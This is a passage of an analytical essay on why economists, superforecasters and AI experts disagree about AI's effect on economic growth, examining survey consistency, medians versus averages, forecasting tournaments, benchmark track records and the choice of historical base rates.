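The economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress and still forecast growth of 2.5 percent, close to the recent rate. This can look like a contradiction, but it is easy to test. Their median forecasts for 2025–29 were 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate one and 3.3 percent in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average odds gives

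0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

which matches their unconditional forecast. The table repeats the calculation for the other groups and for the later period, in percent per year.

| Group | 2025–29, from scenarios | 2025–29, actual forecast | 2045–49, from scenarios | 2045–49, actual forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| AI experts | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
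| Superforecasters | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| General public | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

The economists' and superforecasters' forecasts are almost perfectly consistent. Only the AI experts' forecasts show a sizeable gap, and it isn't necessarily a mistake, because medians don't have to add up the way averages do. Many AI experts forecast high growth in the faster scenarios. Those forecasts raise a weighted average, but they barely affect the median forecast of someone who thinks those scenarios are unlikely.

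The checks for inconsistent answers probably don't explain the close match. Karger and colleagues queried any overall forecast that lay outside the range of the expert's own scenario forecasts, and excluded the answers if the expert didn't correct them. An economist who forecast 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent in the three scenarios could still have passed this check with any overall forecast from 2.0 to 3.3 percent. A separate check against the weighted average of the scenarios caught only enormous mismatches.

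They also asked experts to double-check any growth forecast above 30 percent or below minus 2 percent, though they could leave it unchanged. Together, the reviews and exclusions made the results slightly more cautious. For example, the superforecasters' median for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario fell from 4.5 to 4.0 percent.

The consistency test shows that economists combined their own beliefs sensibly, but not whether 3.3 percent is a good forecast for the rapid scenario. An economist who had forecast 30 percent for that scenario could have passed just as easily by adjusting her overall forecast to match.

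### What a median hides

Suppose an economist thinks the rapid scenario would most likely bring growth of about 3.3 percent, but sees a one-in-ten chance that it would bring 30 percent. If she gives the scenario a 14 percent chance, the overall chance of 30 percent growth is 1.4 percent. Her average forecast rises by 0.014 × (30 − 3.3), or nearly 0.4 percentage points. Her median rises by only about 0.03 points, so she would still report 2.5 percent.

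Over longer periods, the average and the median differ much more. If growth is 2.5 percent a year, output after 25 years is 1.9 times its present level. Adding a 1.4 percent chance of 30 percent annual growth for those 25 years raises the average outcome to almost 12 times the present level but leaves the median at 1.9. Most of that average comes from a future that will probably never happen, so it would be a bad guide for someone planning a pension. But a government deciding whether to prepare for explosive growth needs to know about the 1.4 percent chance, which the median doesn't show.

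The low and high forecasts add only a little information. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10 percent chance that growth in 2045–49 would exceed 7 percent. An economist could give that forecast while ruling out growth above 9 percent or while seeing a serious chance of 30 percent. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts, which widened the range to reflect their disagreement, they found a 10 percent chance that growth would exceed 8.4 percent. But they had to fit curves to get this figure, and a bell curve gives almost no probability to growth of 30 percent. To learn how likely economists think explosive growth is, researchers would have to ask them directly.

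The median economist in the survey puts the chance of an explosion below one in ten, even in the rapid scenario. That could still be a risk most people would want to take seriously, so the survey doesn't show that economists dismiss the possibility.

### Higher odds, similar growth

In February 2026, the LEAP panel's economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20 percent, compared with 10 percent among the original economists. Yet both groups' unconditional growth forecast for 2025–29 was 2.5 percent. For 2045–49, the LEAP economists forecast 3.0 percent, compared with the original group's 2.5 percent.

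This is what one would expect from people who think rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth. Raising its probability by ten percentage points would then add only 0.1 points to their growth forecast, and even certainty would add about one point.

Impressive new models should therefore have little effect on economists' growth forecasts unless economists also change their minds about how such models affect the economy. The comparison between the two surveys is only suggestive, because Karger and colleagues note that the higher odds could reflect either the later date or the different mix of respondents.

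### Starting beliefs

If the disagreement is about economics, the two sides might be able to settle it by talking. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice. Asterisk describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. At the start, the median superforecaster put the chance at 5 percent and the median AI expert put it at 25 percent.

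Participants then read one another's arguments. They could win rewards for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting what the other group would say. The superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent while the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent, so the gap between the groups widened.

The institute's second attempt, published in 2024, paired people who were sceptical about the dangers of AI with people who were concerned about them. The 22 participants each spent between 20 and 80 hours on it over two months, and had to summarise the other side's main arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts still didn't converge. It's hard to blame this on people not listening, though the dispute was mainly about danger, so the study is only indirect evidence about growth.

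The Asterisk essay attributes the disagreement to weak arguments on both sides. People judge an argument against what they already believe, and those beliefs come from a lifetime of evidence that mostly has nothing to do with AI. Weak new evidence shouldn't change anyone's mind very much. One of the essay's examples is Jones and Tonetti's growth model, which predicts explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so readers can keep whichever belief they started with.

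Suppose both groups in the tournament saw a piece of evidence that was twice as likely to turn up if explosive growth was coming as if it wasn't. By Bayes' rule, a superforecaster who had given explosive growth a 5 percent chance should move to 9.5 percent, and an AI expert who had given it 25 percent should move to 40 percent. They would still disagree widely, though both had reasoned correctly from the same evidence. To bring the superforecaster up to the AI expert's original 25 percent, the evidence would have to be more than six times as likely if explosive growth was coming as if it wasn't.

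This convincingly explains why the debate goes on, but it doesn't settle whether the split is about AI or economics. The tournament's growth question didn't specify an AI scenario, so a superforecaster could answer 5 percent because she doubted either that human-level AI would arrive or that it would matter much. The account also doesn't explain why the superforecasters moved away from the AI experts, since weak arguments should have left them roughly where they were.

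*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) traces the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts, 0.1 and 30 percent of extra growth a year, to three assumptions. It also argues that people can already test some of what divides the two sides. Such tests should help with forecasts for the next few years, but they will help less with forecasts about human-level AI, because today's evidence comes from an economy in which people still do most of the work.

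### The record on AI progress

The part of the dispute that concerns AI progress does have a track record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro years earlier than LEAP's experts had expected, and the median expert had forecast 14 percent for 2026. In an earlier study, both superforecasters and specialists underestimated progress on three other tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

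A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the coding result came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved just one each, but together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a score of 33 percent is compatible with a true success rate of about 15 to 58 percent. But even the bottom of that range is slightly above what the median expert expected for the following year.

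Forecasters also disagreed a lot about this benchmark, and some were much more accurate than the median forecast. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60 percent by 2030. If those forecasters are also right about other AI questions, their growth forecasts will deserve more weight.

Repeated underestimates of AI progress are a good reason to raise the odds that it will be rapid. They are much weaker evidence about growth after that progress has happened, because forecasts of that growth can't be tested yet. AI has apparently met the slow scenario's software standard about four years early, yet US growth has stayed close to the 2.5 percent economists predicted, which gives their view some support. But the AI of 2026 can't do most jobs, so this is weak evidence about growth with AI that can.

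### Which history to use

Superforecasters relied most on past growth. A base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, is usually a sound starting point for a forecast, but it is hard to decide which cases are similar to human-level AI.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of a probability from a small number of cases. If something has happened in *s* out of *n* cases, the estimated chance that it will happen in the next case is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The table shows this estimate for three ways of choosing the cases.

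| Similar cases | How many brought a leap in growth | Estimated chance next time |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-centuries of US growth since 1875 | 0 of 6 | 13% |
| Electricity, the combustion engine, computers and the internet | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| The arrival of farming and of industry | 2 of 2 | 75% |

None of these is a serious forecast. The rule pulls estimates from small samples towards 50 percent, and the last row is biased because Hanson picked farming and industry for their large changes in growth. But the table shows how two careful people can both rely on history and reach very different odds. Most of the difference comes from which cases they choose, and they can't determine the right choice from data on past growth, however much they have.

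Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, a summary of a talk by Tamay Besiroglu, shows how far apart the two groups can be. In a survey of leading growth economists, most put a 90 percent chance on average growth between 1 and 4 percent a year over the coming century. That range is close to recent experience, and it leaves only a 10 percent chance for all other outcomes, including those caused by war, collapse or explosive growth from AI. Paul Christiano, by contrast, gave a 40 percent chance that a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun, would exist by 2040. His forecast makes sense only to someone who starts from what physics allows and gives past growth very little weight.

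In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate about explosive growth, the sceptic grants that growth has accelerated before, and that some Asian economies grew by more than 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones, so he sees some chance of another acceleration. But he points out that a sudden influx of intelligence didn't cause any of those episodes, and that several transformative technologies since the Industrial Revolution arrived without explosive growth.

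The first of these points weakens both sides' arguments. If no past boom came from machines that could think, past booms are poor evidence that such machines would cause one. A century of steady growth is also poor evidence that they wouldn't, since electricity and computers still needed people to do most of the work.

Past growth is therefore a much better guide to the unconditional forecast than to the one for the rapid scenario. An economist who gives that scenario a 14 percent chance can reasonably begin her unconditional forecast with the growth rates of recent decades. But the rapid scenario assumes machines that can do nearly everything people do, and those machines would largely remove a limit that the economy had in those decades. She can still use history to estimate how long it takes to pass a law or build a power station. To forecast growth of only 3.5 percent in the rapid scenario,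 she also needs an argument that such delays would still hold growth down two decades later.
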